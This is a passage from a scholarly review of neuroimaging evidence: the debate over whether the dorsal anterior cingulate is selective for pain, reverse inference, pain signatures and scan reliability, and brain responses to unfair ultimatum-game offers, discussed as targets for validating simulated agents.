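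Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that all this variety came from forward inference. The two UCLA psychologists had long claimed that social rejection and physical pain share brain mechanisms. They had a particular interest in the result because dACC activity during exclusion would be much better evidence of hurt if the region were selective for pain.

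They used Neurosynth when it contained 10,903 studies. The forward maps confirmed that terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience all predicted some activity in the dACC. On the reverse maps, only the pain terms covered much of the region. They then compared "pain" with "executive," "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC. "Pain" was statistically reliably linked to seven of the points, "conflict" to one, and the other two terms to none. "Pain" also had the highest score of any psychological term at six points.

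Lieberman and Eisenberger said the earlier confusion arose because many researchers had mislabeled activity in the supplementary motor area, just above the dACC, as dACC activity. They also reported a similar preference for pain in the anterior insula.

Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied within days in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He accepted that part of the dACC is preferentially linked to pain but objected to the word "selective."

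His first objection was that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared pain with only three other groups of terms, although Neurosynth had more than 3,000. They left out other functions researchers had proposed for the region, including fear, learning about value, and control of the heart and other organs.

Yarkoni also objected to their use of z-scores. A z-score indicates how confident one can be that a link exists, and it rises with the amount of data, so a weak link in a large literature can get a higher score than a strong link in a small one. When he ranked terms by posterior probability instead, pain no longer ranked first in most of the dACC. At one location the leading terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another they were "aversive," "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned," all at 78% or 79%, and pain ranked lower.

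Even those percentages are easy to misread, because Neurosynth sets the prior for every term at 50%. Yarkoni notes in *Still not selective* that only about 3.5% of the studies in the database used the word "pain," compared with 16% for "memory" and 18% for "motor." A posterior of 82% with a prior of 50% means a selectivity ratio of about 4.6. With a prior of 3.5%, the same ratio gives a posterior of about 14%. Yarkoni found that the posterior for "pain" was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC and that the posterior for "motor" was higher, so "motor" would be a better guess than "pain" for someone who knew only that the dACC was active.

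Lieberman and Eisenberger answered on Lieberman's blog. They said they had asked whether the accumulated evidence supported an inference from dACC activity to each process, and had not been trying to compare the sizes of the effects. They also distinguished a strong sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the dACC, from the weak sense they had meant, in which pain is a more reliable source of dACC activity than executive control, conflict or salience. Yarkoni replied that nobody normally uses the word in the weak sense, and that nobody can infer pain from a scan without estimating the probability of pain.

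Ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Poldrack, Shackman and Yarkoni, then took the dispute to the journal that had published the original article, in a letter titled *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. Members of Wager's laboratory classified the first 240 by hand from their titles and abstracts, and found that 12% were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) lists the other main topics: attention (19%), emotion and memory (12% each), and language (8%). The letter added that recordings from single cells show that only a small minority of dACC neurons respond to pain.

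Lieberman, Eisenberger and two colleagues replied in the same journal that year with a paper whose title called for "fair priors." Neurosynth contains far more studies of cognition than of pain, so a count of studies will favor cognition regardless of what the region does. They thought a fair comparison should correct for that imbalance.

They are right that the 12% figure alone doesn't show that the dACC has no preference for pain. If pain was the topic of about 3.5% of all the studies, which is only a rough guess from the word count, then 12% of the studies near this point is more than chance would produce, and the selectivity ratio is about 3.8. That is somewhat higher than Poldrack's 2.3 for Broca's area and language, but still modest. Activity at that point would raise a 10% prior probability of pain to about 30%.

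How often a topic appears in the literature is also weak evidence of what a particular participant is feeling. Neither 3.5% nor 50% is the right prior for a person who has just been left out of a game, and no database contains the right one.

Lieberman and Eisenberger may have been right about part of the anatomy too. When other researchers tested pain, conflict and prediction error in the same people, the effects of conflict and prediction error overlapped higher up, and the effect of pain appeared lower down. Careful localization can therefore improve an inference. But the weak sense of selectivity doesn't help much with validating a social drive, because it compares pain with three alternative explanations that a researcher may not need to rule out. In an exclusion study, it is more urgent to rule out explanations such as surprise at not getting the ball.

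### Newer evidence on selectivity

Databases of words and coordinates are imprecise, and recent studies have used the scans themselves. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* (Kwon, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of the insula. It combined scans of 540 people from 36 datasets, nine for each of four domains: bodily pain, appetitive processes (responses to things people want), aversive processes without bodily pain, and cognitive control. Each domain included three kinds of task, so a region could not count as "pain-selective" by responding to only one kind of pain.

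A voxel counted as selective only if there was evidence of activation in one domain and evidence of *no* activation in the other three. Some voxels in each domain met this standard, and the researchers validated these selective zones with data from another 608 people. But the upper front of the insula, on both sides, was active in all four domains, which agrees with what Chang and colleagues had found by a very different method.

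Kwon and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the domain from the relative pattern of activity within the insula, then tested it on studies not used in training. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 75% of the time for pain, 61% for appetitive processes and 52% for cognitive control. For aversive processes, it was right only 33% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing, and it often confused them with appetitive ones.

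This result weakens the case for identifying a social drive from insula activity alone. An unfair offer or an exclusion is unpleasant but causes no bodily pain, so it would most naturally belong in the aversive domain, which the classifier could not identify. A modeler would also need to distinguish different kinds of aversion from one another, while the classifier only had to distinguish "aversive" from three broad alternatives.

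Kwon and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting their selective zones. A voxel that responds only to pain among the four domains probably contains neurons that respond preferentially to different things.

In the preprint *Heterogeneity of human insular cortex*, Cai and Menon (2025) analyzed data from 524 people who each did seven tasks. They concluded that the upper front of the insula responds selectively to cognitive control, while the lower front responds more to emotional and social information. Kwon and colleagues, however, found the upper front active in every domain. This apparent conflict may come from the choice of tasks, because a region can look selective for control in one set of tasks and unselective in a wider set. Cai and Menon's tasks covered executive function, social cognition, emotion, language and movement, but not physical pain.

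Recent evidence on the dACC is thinner. A 2025 conference poster by Yao, Liu and colleagues, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, tested the idea that the region helps people adjust their behavior in response to any kind of threat or error. They scanned 23 adults during painful heat, the threat of a shock and a difficult cognitive task. Comparing these conditions in the same people is the right design, but the sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

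### Defenses of reverse inference

Some researchers took Poldrack's criticism to mean that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a 2023 imaging study, calls this conclusion unwarranted and too pessimistic. Several philosophers and psychologists have defended more careful versions of reverse inference.

Florian Hutzler argued in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014) that researchers should calculate selectivity within a single kind of task. The anterior insula's responses to tastes and tones don't matter if the participant only sees offers in an ultimatum game. Because fewer other processes could activate the region, it may be active much less often when the process of interest is absent, and the posterior probability that the process occurred can rise from about 0.23 to about 0.64.

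This is a good defense, and it suits laboratory tasks well. But restricting the inference to one task can also weaken it, since the task may rule out only the rival explanations that were easy to distinguish anyway. Researchers still have to estimate how often the region is active when a responder sees an unfair offer without getting angry, which requires an independent way to tell who is angry, such as choices, reports or facial expressions. The result also may not hold outside the task. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) notes that methods for reading specific mental states from scans often achieve high accuracy within a narrow set of tasks, with little evidence that they work in new settings.

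*In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014), by the philosopher Edouard Machery, proposes comparing two hypotheses by how well each predicts the activity, instead of asking how probable a process is. If anger produces activity in the region 60% of the time and surprise produces it 20% of the time, observing the activity supports anger over surprise by a factor of 3. The comparison doesn't require a prior probability for either process.

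This comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The activity supports anger *over surprise*, but both may be improbable, and a third process may predict the activity better than either. The comparison is also useless when the activity is about equally probable under both hypotheses, as may often be the case in a region that responds to nearly everything. Still, it suits modelers fairly well, because they usually have two or three candidate circuits and want to know which one the data favor.

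Others defend reverse inference as inference to the best explanation, the everyday reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose a disease from symptoms. In *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience* (2022), Fabrizio Calzavarini and Gustavo Cevolani separate a weak form, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which accepts the hypothesis as justified. The weak form is hard to object to, but how well the strong form holds up depends on how many explanations the researcher has considered and on other evidence, such as what participants choose and say.

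The impunity game study by Takagishi and colleagues shows how the strong form of this inference can fail. Emotion and the gap between the two shares could each explain the insula activity they found, and when two explanations fit equally well, there are no grounds for calling either one the best. A behavioral experiment that varied the gap and the insult separately would do more to distinguish them than a better argument.

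### Matching labels and matching numbers

A simulated agent can match a brain in two ways, and only one of them requires reverse inference.

One way to compare an agent with the brain is to match labels. A modeler builds an agent with a variable called "unfairness," which goes up after unfair offers. Earlier experiments have found that the anterior insula is more active after unfair offers, so the modeler calls this activity the brain's unfairness signal and says that the agent reproduces it. This claim depends entirely on the shared name. If the insula was responding to surprise, the agent's variable and the brain's signal go up on the same occasions for different reasons. There may also be no unfairness signal to find, since Byrnes doesn't expect innate circuits to correspond neatly to English emotion words.

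The second approach is to use the agent's variable to predict how large the measured signal will be on each trial, then test whether these predictions match the measurements better than those of rival models. This is called forward inference because it reasons from how the circuit might work to the signal it should produce. The modeler doesn't need to know beforehand what the brain region does.

Suppose a responder sees five offers, each a share of $10. In one model, the signal follows the gap between the two players' shares. In another, it follows surprise, meaning the size of the difference between the offer and what the responder expected. The responder starts out expecting $5 and moves that expectation halfway toward each new offer.

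| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | $5 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $5 |
| **Gap model** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Surprise model** | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.6 |

Both models predict a positive unfair-minus-fair contrast. The average signals for unfair and fair offers are 6 and 0 in the gap model, and about 1.8 and 1.3 in the surprise model. Finding only that unfair offers produced more activity would therefore not distinguish the models, but examining individual trials could. If the gap model is right, the signal should stay high through the three low offers and disappear on trial 5. If the surprise model is right, it should fade over the low offers and return when the proposer is suddenly generous.

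The comparison can use the same reasoning as Machery's. After scaling each model's predictions to fit the measurements, the modeler adds up the squared errors. If the noise is independent from trial to trial and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

ln(likelihood ratio) = (squared error of surprise model − squared error of gap model) / 2σ²

If the totals are 10 for the surprise model and 4 for the gap model, and σ is 1, then the logarithm is 3, so the measurements are about 20 times as probable under the gap model. A model with more adjustable settings tends to fit better by chance, so the modeler should choose the settings using some of the data and test the predictions on the rest.

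The match between temporal-difference learning and the activity of dopamine neurons was of this kind, and it would have been just as good if the signal had no name.

Matching numbers has limits too. A model can fit better than every alternative the modeler thought of and still be wrong. If every low offer in an experiment is also rare, the gap and surprise models may make nearly the same predictions. A region may also track a quantity that another part of the brain calculates. So if the gap model fit best, that would show that the signal tracks the gap better than it tracks surprise, but not that the region *produces* a dislike of unfairness or that the responder felt any. Claiming either would mean matching labels again, and would need the extra evidence that reverse inference requires.

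## Brain-wide patterns and the reliability of scans

Many mental states raise the average activity of the anterior insula or the dACC, so the average is a weak clue to which state a person is in. The pattern of activity within a region may be a better clue, because two states could produce the same average activity with different voxels more active in each. A *pattern signature* is a fixed set of weights over many brain locations, which researchers train to predict one state and then test on new people and tasks. Researchers have trained signatures for physical pain, other people's pain, rejection and reward.

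### How a signature works

Suppose a scanner measures three locations while someone feels painful heat, and again while they feel rejected. The signature's score is each location's activity times its weight, added up:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Average activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Pain** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 |
| **Rejection** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |

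The average is the same in both states, but the scores differ widely. Doubling the response to rejection would leave its score at 0. But if extra alertness added 3 units at every location, the rejection score would rise to 6, so a general increase in activity can still change a signature's score.

Real signatures have thousands of weights, which an algorithm fits to data. A well-studied example is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which Wager, Atlas and colleagues trained on 20 healthy people in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013). They heated each person's forearm 12 times at each of four levels, from harmless warmth to strong pain. For each person and level, they averaged the trials into one map of brain activity and paired it with the person's average rating. The algorithm then fitted the weights to predict the ratings from the maps.

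With only 80 maps and thousands of weights, an algorithm can match the ratings perfectly by memorizing noise. Wager and colleagues reduced this risk by using only regions that Neurosynth linked to pain, and by compressing the maps into fewer patterns that tend to vary together. They also used cross-validation, fitting the weights on 19 people, predicting the ratings of the person left out, and repeating this for each person. The predictions correlated 0.74 with the actual ratings and were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

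A model's fit to its own training data would have been a poor guide to how well it predicts new data. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) shuffled the outcomes in a different dataset to leave nothing real to predict. Without cross-validation, their models still reached a correlation of about 0.5.

Once the weights are final, researchers apply them to new people without any refitting.

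### What 100% accuracy means

In a forced-choice test, the researcher takes two maps from the same person, one from each condition, and labels the one with the higher score as the more painful. Here are made-up scores for two people:

| | Painful heat | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **Cara** | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Dev** | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The forced-choice test is right for both people, so its accuracy is 100%. A diagnosis is harder because the doctor has one map and must compare it with a threshold that is the same for everyone. With a threshold of 1.4, two of the four maps get the wrong label, because Cara's warmth counts as pain and Dev's pain goes undetected.

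Forced choice works better because each person serves as their own baseline, which removes differences in overall signal between people and scanners. But the test always labels one map as more painful, even if neither condition hurt.

Wager and colleagues reported both kinds of accuracy. In the threshold test, sensitivity is the percentage of cases in the first condition that scored above the threshold, and specificity is the percentage in the second condition that scored below it.

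| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat vs. warmth (33 new people) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Strong vs. mild warmth, neither painful (same study) | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Painful heat vs. photo of an ex-partner (40 people after a breakup) | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Photo of an ex-partner vs. photo of a friend (same study) | 27% | 88% | 56% |

The second row shows why a perfect forced-choice result can mislead. The signature's score was always higher for the stronger warmth, though participants had rated both levels as painless. The higher score reflected a more intense sensation, and it could be interpreted as pain only if one condition were already known to hurt.

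The threshold results in the third row are also weaker than the 95% figure. Photos of the ex-partner produced a score above the threshold 27% of the time, so such a score was about three times as likely during pain as during rejection. If pain had a prior probability of 10% and rejection were the only alternative, a score above the threshold would raise the probability of pain to about 26%.

Even so, the study gave good evidence that patterns can carry information that is lost in averages. The anterior insula, the dACC and a sensory region each responded to the ex-partner's photo overall. When Wager and colleagues used only the weights within one of these regions, the signature still distinguished pain from warmth and from rejection, with an average forced-choice accuracy of 78%, but it was close to chance at telling the ex-partner's photo from the friend's.

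### What a usable target needs

To validate a simulated drive, a signature has to respond reliably when the drive is active. It also has to stay low during the states most easily confused with that drive, work in new tasks and laboratories, and give similar results when the same person repeats the task. The NPS meets some of these requirements better than others.

The neurologic pain signature (NPS) transfers well to other kinds of pain. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, list studies in which it tracked pain from pressure and electric shocks as well as heat. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, the NPS had a forced-choice accuracy of 87% to 100% for pain or discomfort in the stomach, rectum and esophagus. Han and colleagues also mention a person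 with a mutation that prevents pain, who lacked the usual NPS response.

Its specificity depends on the comparison. According to Han and colleagues, the signature doesn't respond to threat cues, unpleasant pictures or the sight of someone else's pain. But *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* reports that the score rose when participants had trouble breathing, expected to have trouble breathing, or moved their fingers. In the larger of its two experiments, with 40 people, finger movement had the biggest effect (1.44 standard deviations, against 0.90 for breathlessness), which tests of only unpleasant experiences would have missed. These increases don't show that the score was as high as it would be in pain, but they make a raised score harder to interpret.

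The signature also misses part of what people mean by pain. Han and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which placebo treatments reduced reported pain by 0.66 standard deviations but reduced the NPS response by only 0.07. They consider this an advantage because a drug trial may need a measure that placebos don't affect, but it would be a limitation for a modeler who wanted to reproduce how much something hurts. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing pain signatures could not predict how much pain showed on people's faces, and proposes a separate signature for facial expression that overlaps little or not at all with the others.

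A signature for a social drive would be harder to make. Experimenters can set a heating device to 47°C and know roughly how people will respond, but they can't control indignation that precisely. They would have to train the algorithm on people's reports or on the type of offer. If unfair offers were also rarer in the training data, the algorithm could learn to detect surprise instead, and cross-validation wouldn't reveal the mistake because the people left out would have seen the same mix of offers.

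### Decoding a state and finding its mechanism

If a signature predicts a state accurately, the scan contains information about that state, but the brain may not use that information the way the signature does, or at all. Similarly, a mechanic can estimate a car's speed from its engine noise even though the noise doesn't make the car move.

The weights can also be misleading about where a process happens. Suppose activity at one location reflects pain plus noise from breathing, while activity at another reflects only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives a clean measure of pain, so a good algorithm will give the second location a large negative weight even though it has nothing to do with pain. A location that is involved in pain may get a weight near zero because a neighboring location already supplies the same information.

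To show that the brain uses a pattern, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the person's experience or behavior changed with it. Wager and colleagues ran a related test by giving 21 people remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. At the highest concentration, the signature response was 53% lower, whether or not participants knew they were getting the drug. This was a useful test of sensitivity, but opioids act in many parts of the nervous system, so the drug might have reduced the pain and the pattern through separate mechanisms.

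A modeler could still try to predict a signature's score without assuming that the brain calculates anything like it. Copying the signature's weights into an agent, as if they described how the brain is wired, would be a mistake.

### Stability from one scan to the next

Researchers often measure stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In simplified form:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from noise)

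An ICC of 1 means the differences between people are exactly the same in a second scan, and an ICC of 0 means they are all noise. Researchers commonly call values below 0.4 poor and values above 0.75 excellent.

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined earlier estimates of the test-retest reliability of activity in single brain regions. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.397 in the 77 sets of results that included every value calculated, and 0.705 in the 13 that included only the higher or statistically significant values. Selective reporting had therefore made scans look much more reliable than they were.

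Elliott and colleagues then analyzed 11 common tasks in two newer datasets, in which 45 and 20 people had returned for a second scan after a few months. ICCs for the tasks' target regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The scanners did not cause this low reliability, since measurements of average cortical thickness had ICCs of about 0.95. In the earlier studies, measurements were less reliable in regions below the cortex than in cortical ones, which is a problem for research on the ventral striatum.

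All 11 tasks still activated the expected regions in the group as a whole. Suppose people's true responses average 1 unit and differ between people by a standard deviation of 0.1, while noise adds a standard deviation of 0.2. The ICC is then a poor 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. Yet the average for 25 people would have a standard error of only about 0.045, so the group effect would be clear. A group contrast with a low ICC can therefore still be a validation target, but it can't be used to decide which participants feel a drive more strongly.

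Contrasting two conditions can lower the ICC, because subtraction removes much of what is stable about a person and combines the noise from both conditions.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, replied that small samples and outdated single-region measures had made the picture look too bleak. Kragel and colleagues pointed to signatures with short-term ICCs above 0.75, and noted that some uses of brain measures don't require stable differences between people. Wager, whose laboratory developed the NPS, is a co-author of this reply and of the paper by Han and colleagues, which gives the fullest figures for the signature:

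| Time between measurements | Average trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 69.5 | 0.84 |
| 5 days | 30 | 0.74 |
| 1 month | 5 | 0.46 |

The studies with longer gaps also had fewer trials, so these figures don't show how quickly reliability fades. Han and colleagues estimate that excellent reliability takes at least 60 trials per person. Their signature was also much better at following changes within a person than at comparing people, with an effect size of 1.45 for predicting someone's pain ratings from trial to trial and 0.49 for predicting who reported more pain than others.

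Measures closer to social drives have shown mixed reliability. *Test–retest reliability of laser evoked pain perception and fMRI BOLD responses* reports ICCs of 0.55 and 0.45 for the left and right anterior insula and about 0.7 for the anterior cingulate, all with wide margins of error. In *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation*, signatures for negative emotion had internal consistencies between 0.48 and 0.72. These were higher than the consistency of a single cluster of voxels, but the researchers still considered them lower than desirable.

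### Different teams, different answers

A raw scan goes through many processing steps before it becomes a contrast. Researchers correct for head movement, align each brain with a template, blur the image slightly, and choose a statistical threshold. Each step has several reasonable options.

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions about money. Each team answered the same nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a given region was related to a feature of the task. *The Failure of Blobology* lists the percentage of teams that answered yes to each question, which ranged from about 6% to 84% and was between 20% and 40% for several questions. A modeler who relied on a single published analysis for one of those answers could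 easily have built an agent to match an effect that most of the other teams didn't find.

*The Failure of Blobology* also points out that yes-or-no answers add to the disagreement, because two teams with almost identical evidence can give opposite answers if their results fall on either side of a threshold. This is a good reason to make an agent predict the size of an effect instead of whether it was significant.

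Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend analyzing the same data in several ways and reporting all the results. Newer projects make this easier. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* provides results for 1,080 people and five contrasts, each processed in 24 ways. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* tests methods for combining such results into one estimate. A modeler could require the agent's prediction to fall within the range of results from reasonable analyses.

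Signatures avoid some of this flexibility because their weights are fixed before anyone sees the new data. Han and colleagues kept the different processing steps from each original study, and the NPS was still reliable within a day.

### How many people a study needs

Some tests of a simulated drive would depend on differences between people. For example, a modeler might give some agents a stronger dislike of inequality and check whether people who reject more offers have the corresponding brain signal.

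In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people to test how large such studies should be. They correlated traits such as cognitive ability and mental health symptoms with brain measures, mostly brain structure and how activity in different regions fluctuates together at rest. In their main sample of 3,928 children, half of the correlations were weaker than about 0.01, and the strongest that replicated in new data was 0.16.

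With 25 participants, a typical number for brain imaging, chance could move a correlation up or down by as much as 0.52. A true correlation of 0.16 might therefore appear as anything from −0.36 to 0.68. This explains how small studies can find strong correlations that later disappear or reverse.

Spisak and colleagues agreed that studies testing one brain feature at a time need thousands of people, but argued that studies combining many features with proper cross-validation do not. Using one of the same datasets, they found that between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of six traits, or for three when they used Marek and colleagues' algorithm. They warned against generalizing too far from a few traits in an unusually good dataset.

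Neither estimate applies directly to social tasks. A person's choices in a game may be more closely related to brain activity during that game than general intelligence is to brain activity at rest, which would reduce the number of participants needed. But unreliable task contrasts increase that number. Elliott and colleagues calculate that with an ICC of 0.397, a study would need more than 214 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The trust game experiment by van Baar and colleagues, which related people's moral strategies to their brain activity, had 57 participants.

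Marek and colleagues don't call for thousands of participants in studies that compare conditions within the same person, where effects tend to be larger. Testing whether an agent reproduces the average difference between brain responses to unfair and fair offers therefore doesn't require that many people.

### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the best score that any model could be expected to reach, given the noise in the measurements. When the score is a correlation with differences between people, the ceiling is approximately:

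highest expected correlation = √ICC

With the average ICC of 0.397, even a model that predicted everyone's true response exactly would correlate only about 0.63 with the measured responses. A model that reached 0.5 would therefore have achieved about 80% of the maximum possible correlation.

A low ceiling also makes it harder to choose between models. Suppose a wrong model's predictions correlate 0.8 with the right model's. With perfect measurements, the wrong model would score 0.8 and the right one 1. With an ICC of 0.397, they would score about 0.50 and 0.63, and in a small study the wrong model could easily score higher.

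Noise limits predictions for individual trials too. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, the NPS and a second pain signature together explained 25.7% of the variation in pain ratings from single trials. When the researchers averaged groups of 25 trials with similar ratings, the same signatures explained 89.4%. That is almost exactly what one would expect if the unexplained part were independent noise, which averaging would divide by 25:

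0.257 / (0.257 + 0.743/25) ≈ 0.90

Averaging helps only if researchers can repeat the event without changing what it means to the participant. Painful heat still hurts after forty pulses, but many participants in Cyberball would presumably guess that they were playing against a computer if the other players stopped throwing them the ball forty times.

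## Responses to unfair offers

Researchers have studied responders in the ultimatum game by scanning their brains, measuring how much they sweat, disrupting their frontal cortex with magnetic pulses, testing patients with brain damage, and tracking dopamine and serotonin during brain surgery. The imaging studies mostly agree on which regions are more active after an unfair offer. It is much less clear which feature of the offer those regions respond to, and a modeler needs to know this before using the activity as an internal validation target.

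### The first scans

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 responders as they considered ways of dividing $10. Each participant first met ten people and learned that they would play one round with each. In the scanner, participants played ten rounds with these partners and ten with a computer. In ten control rounds, they received money for pressing a button. The experimenters chose the offers in advance and used the same ten for the human partners and the computer: five of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

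Participants accepted all the even splits. They rejected about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers from people, but rejected the same offers from a computer significantly less often.

Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain, the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC). The DLPFC is on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobe, and neuroscientists usually link it to keeping a goal in mind and controlling behavior. The insula responded more to offers of $1 than to offers of $2. It also responded more to an unfair offer from a person than to the same offer from the computer or to a small payment in a control round.

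Participants with a stronger response in the right anterior insula rejected more unfair offers (a correlation of 0.45), and the response was stronger to offers they went on to reject. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) did not predict how often people rejected. But the insula was more active than the DLPFC before a rejection and less active before an acceptance. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that the insula represents the emotional goal of resisting unfairness, that the DLPFC represents the goal of making money, and that the two compete to determine the decision.

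The evidence for this competition is weak. The analysis of choices used only four offers per person, or 76 trials. The statistical tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With 19 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0 to 0.75. Comparing the insula with the DLPFC also means comparing the strength of the BOLD signal in different regions, which Sanfey and colleagues warned against.

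### What later scans agree on

The basic contrast has replicated well. A 2014 meta-analysis of 11 imaging studies of the ultimatum game, with 282 participants in total, found that unfair offers consistently activated the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate, the neighboring supplementary motor area and the cerebellum. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* reports the same contrast in a single sample of 68 people. Both the insula and the cingulate responded again, but the strongest effects were in the cingulate and the nearby medial frontal cortex rather than the insula.

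The insula's link to rejection is less consistent. When the 2014 meta-analysis compared rejecting with accepting, the robust results were in the cingulate, the supplementary motor area and the putamen, which is part of the striatum. *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also links the decision to reject to the dorsal (upper) striatum. *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* reports more insula activity when participants accepted unfair offers or rejected fair ones. Perhaps those choices were harder or more unusual for the people who made them. Insula activity rises reliably after unfair offers, but it is a poor predictor of whether the responder will reject them.

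The meta-analyses also don't show which emotion, if any, unfair offers evoke. Gan and colleagues drew on studies of unfairness, anger and disgust with 3,266 participants. Anger and disgust mostly activated different networks, but responses to unfairness overlapped with both in the insula. A modeler therefore can't use insula activity to decide whether to give an agent something like anger or something like disgust.

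Feng, Luo and Krueger (2014) interpreted their meta-analysis, *Neural signatures of fairness-related normative decision making in the ultimatum game*, in terms of two systems: an intuitive one that motivates people to punish norm violators, and a deliberate one that exerts control, for instance over the wish to take the money. The meta-analysis found where the activity occurs, but the two systems are a reverse inference from those locations.

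### Separating unfairness from a small payoff

An offer of $1 out of $10 is both unfair and small, so a brain response to it could reflect either. The control rounds in the 2003 experiment partly addressed this, since small payments without a proposer produced a weaker insula response.

A better way to separate unfairness from low payoff is to vary the total being split. An offer of $2 is unfair out of $10 but fair out of $4. In *Money talks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014) varied the amount of money and the fairness of the split independently. The insula responded to unfairness. The amount had no overall effect on the insula, but it did affect the size of the unfairness response. So a low payoff doesn't explain the insula response, but an agent whose "unfairness" variable ignored money would fail to reproduce how that response varies with the amount.

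The response also doesn't depend on being able to punish the proposer. The Hokkaido study of the impunity game had no ultimatum game for comparison. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2015) scanned people in both games, and the insula and the dACC responded to unfair offers in each.

### Unfairness to someone else

A responder who gets an unfair offer is also the person it harms, so their reaction could be to the unfairness itself or to being treated unfairly. In *Disentangling self- and fairness-related neural mechanisms involved in the ultimatum game*, Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Civai and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two by having 23 people play for themselves on some trials and for a stranger on others.

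Offers ranged from €1 to €5 out of €10. On a "third-party" trial, the participant decided whether the next pair of players would get the proposed shares or nothing, and neither the participant nor the current proposer earned anything from it. On control trials, the participant or the stranger was offered €1 to €5, with no one else taking a share.

Participants rejected unfair offers about equally often for themselves and for strangers, and they hardly ever refused the free money. Activity in the left anterior insula was higher when they rejected an offer than when they accepted it, whoever the victim was. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, responded more to the game than to free money, but only when the participant was treated unfairly. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that the insula promotes fairness toward anyone, while the medial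 prefrontal region monitors the emotions of being the victim.

The conclusion about the insula is less certain than the one about behavior. The insula cluster linked to rejection had 111 voxels, and significance required more than 109 even with the search limited to regions chosen in advance. Finding no difference between self and stranger in 23 people is also weak evidence that none exists. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) combined many studies in *Brain responses to self- and other- unfairness under resource distribution context* and found that unfairness to oneself or to others activated the anterior insula and the dACC, but unfairness to oneself did so more strongly.

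A drive that responds only to the agent's own losses can't fully explain responses to unfair offers, since people give up a stranger's money to stop a third person from profiting by an unfair split. The insula response also doesn't require a victim of someone else's unfairness. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014) found that when participants divided money themselves, choosing an unequal split activated the dACC, the anterior insula and the DLPFC regardless of who came out ahead. The activity might reflect inequality, the discomfort of breaking a norm, or a more difficult choice.

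### Norm prediction errors

Unfair offers are also unexpected. Before they played, participants in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* predicted an average offer of €8.50 out of €20, or about 43%. An even split is slightly better than that, and a 10% offer is much worse. The standard unfair-minus-fair contrast could therefore be measuring a violated expectation.

Several models of the game replace the equal split with the responder's expectation. The *norm prediction error* is:

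norm prediction error = offer − expected offer

*Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, which describes software for fitting such models, gives a version in which the value of accepting is:

U = offer − α × (amount below expectation) − β × (amount above expectation)

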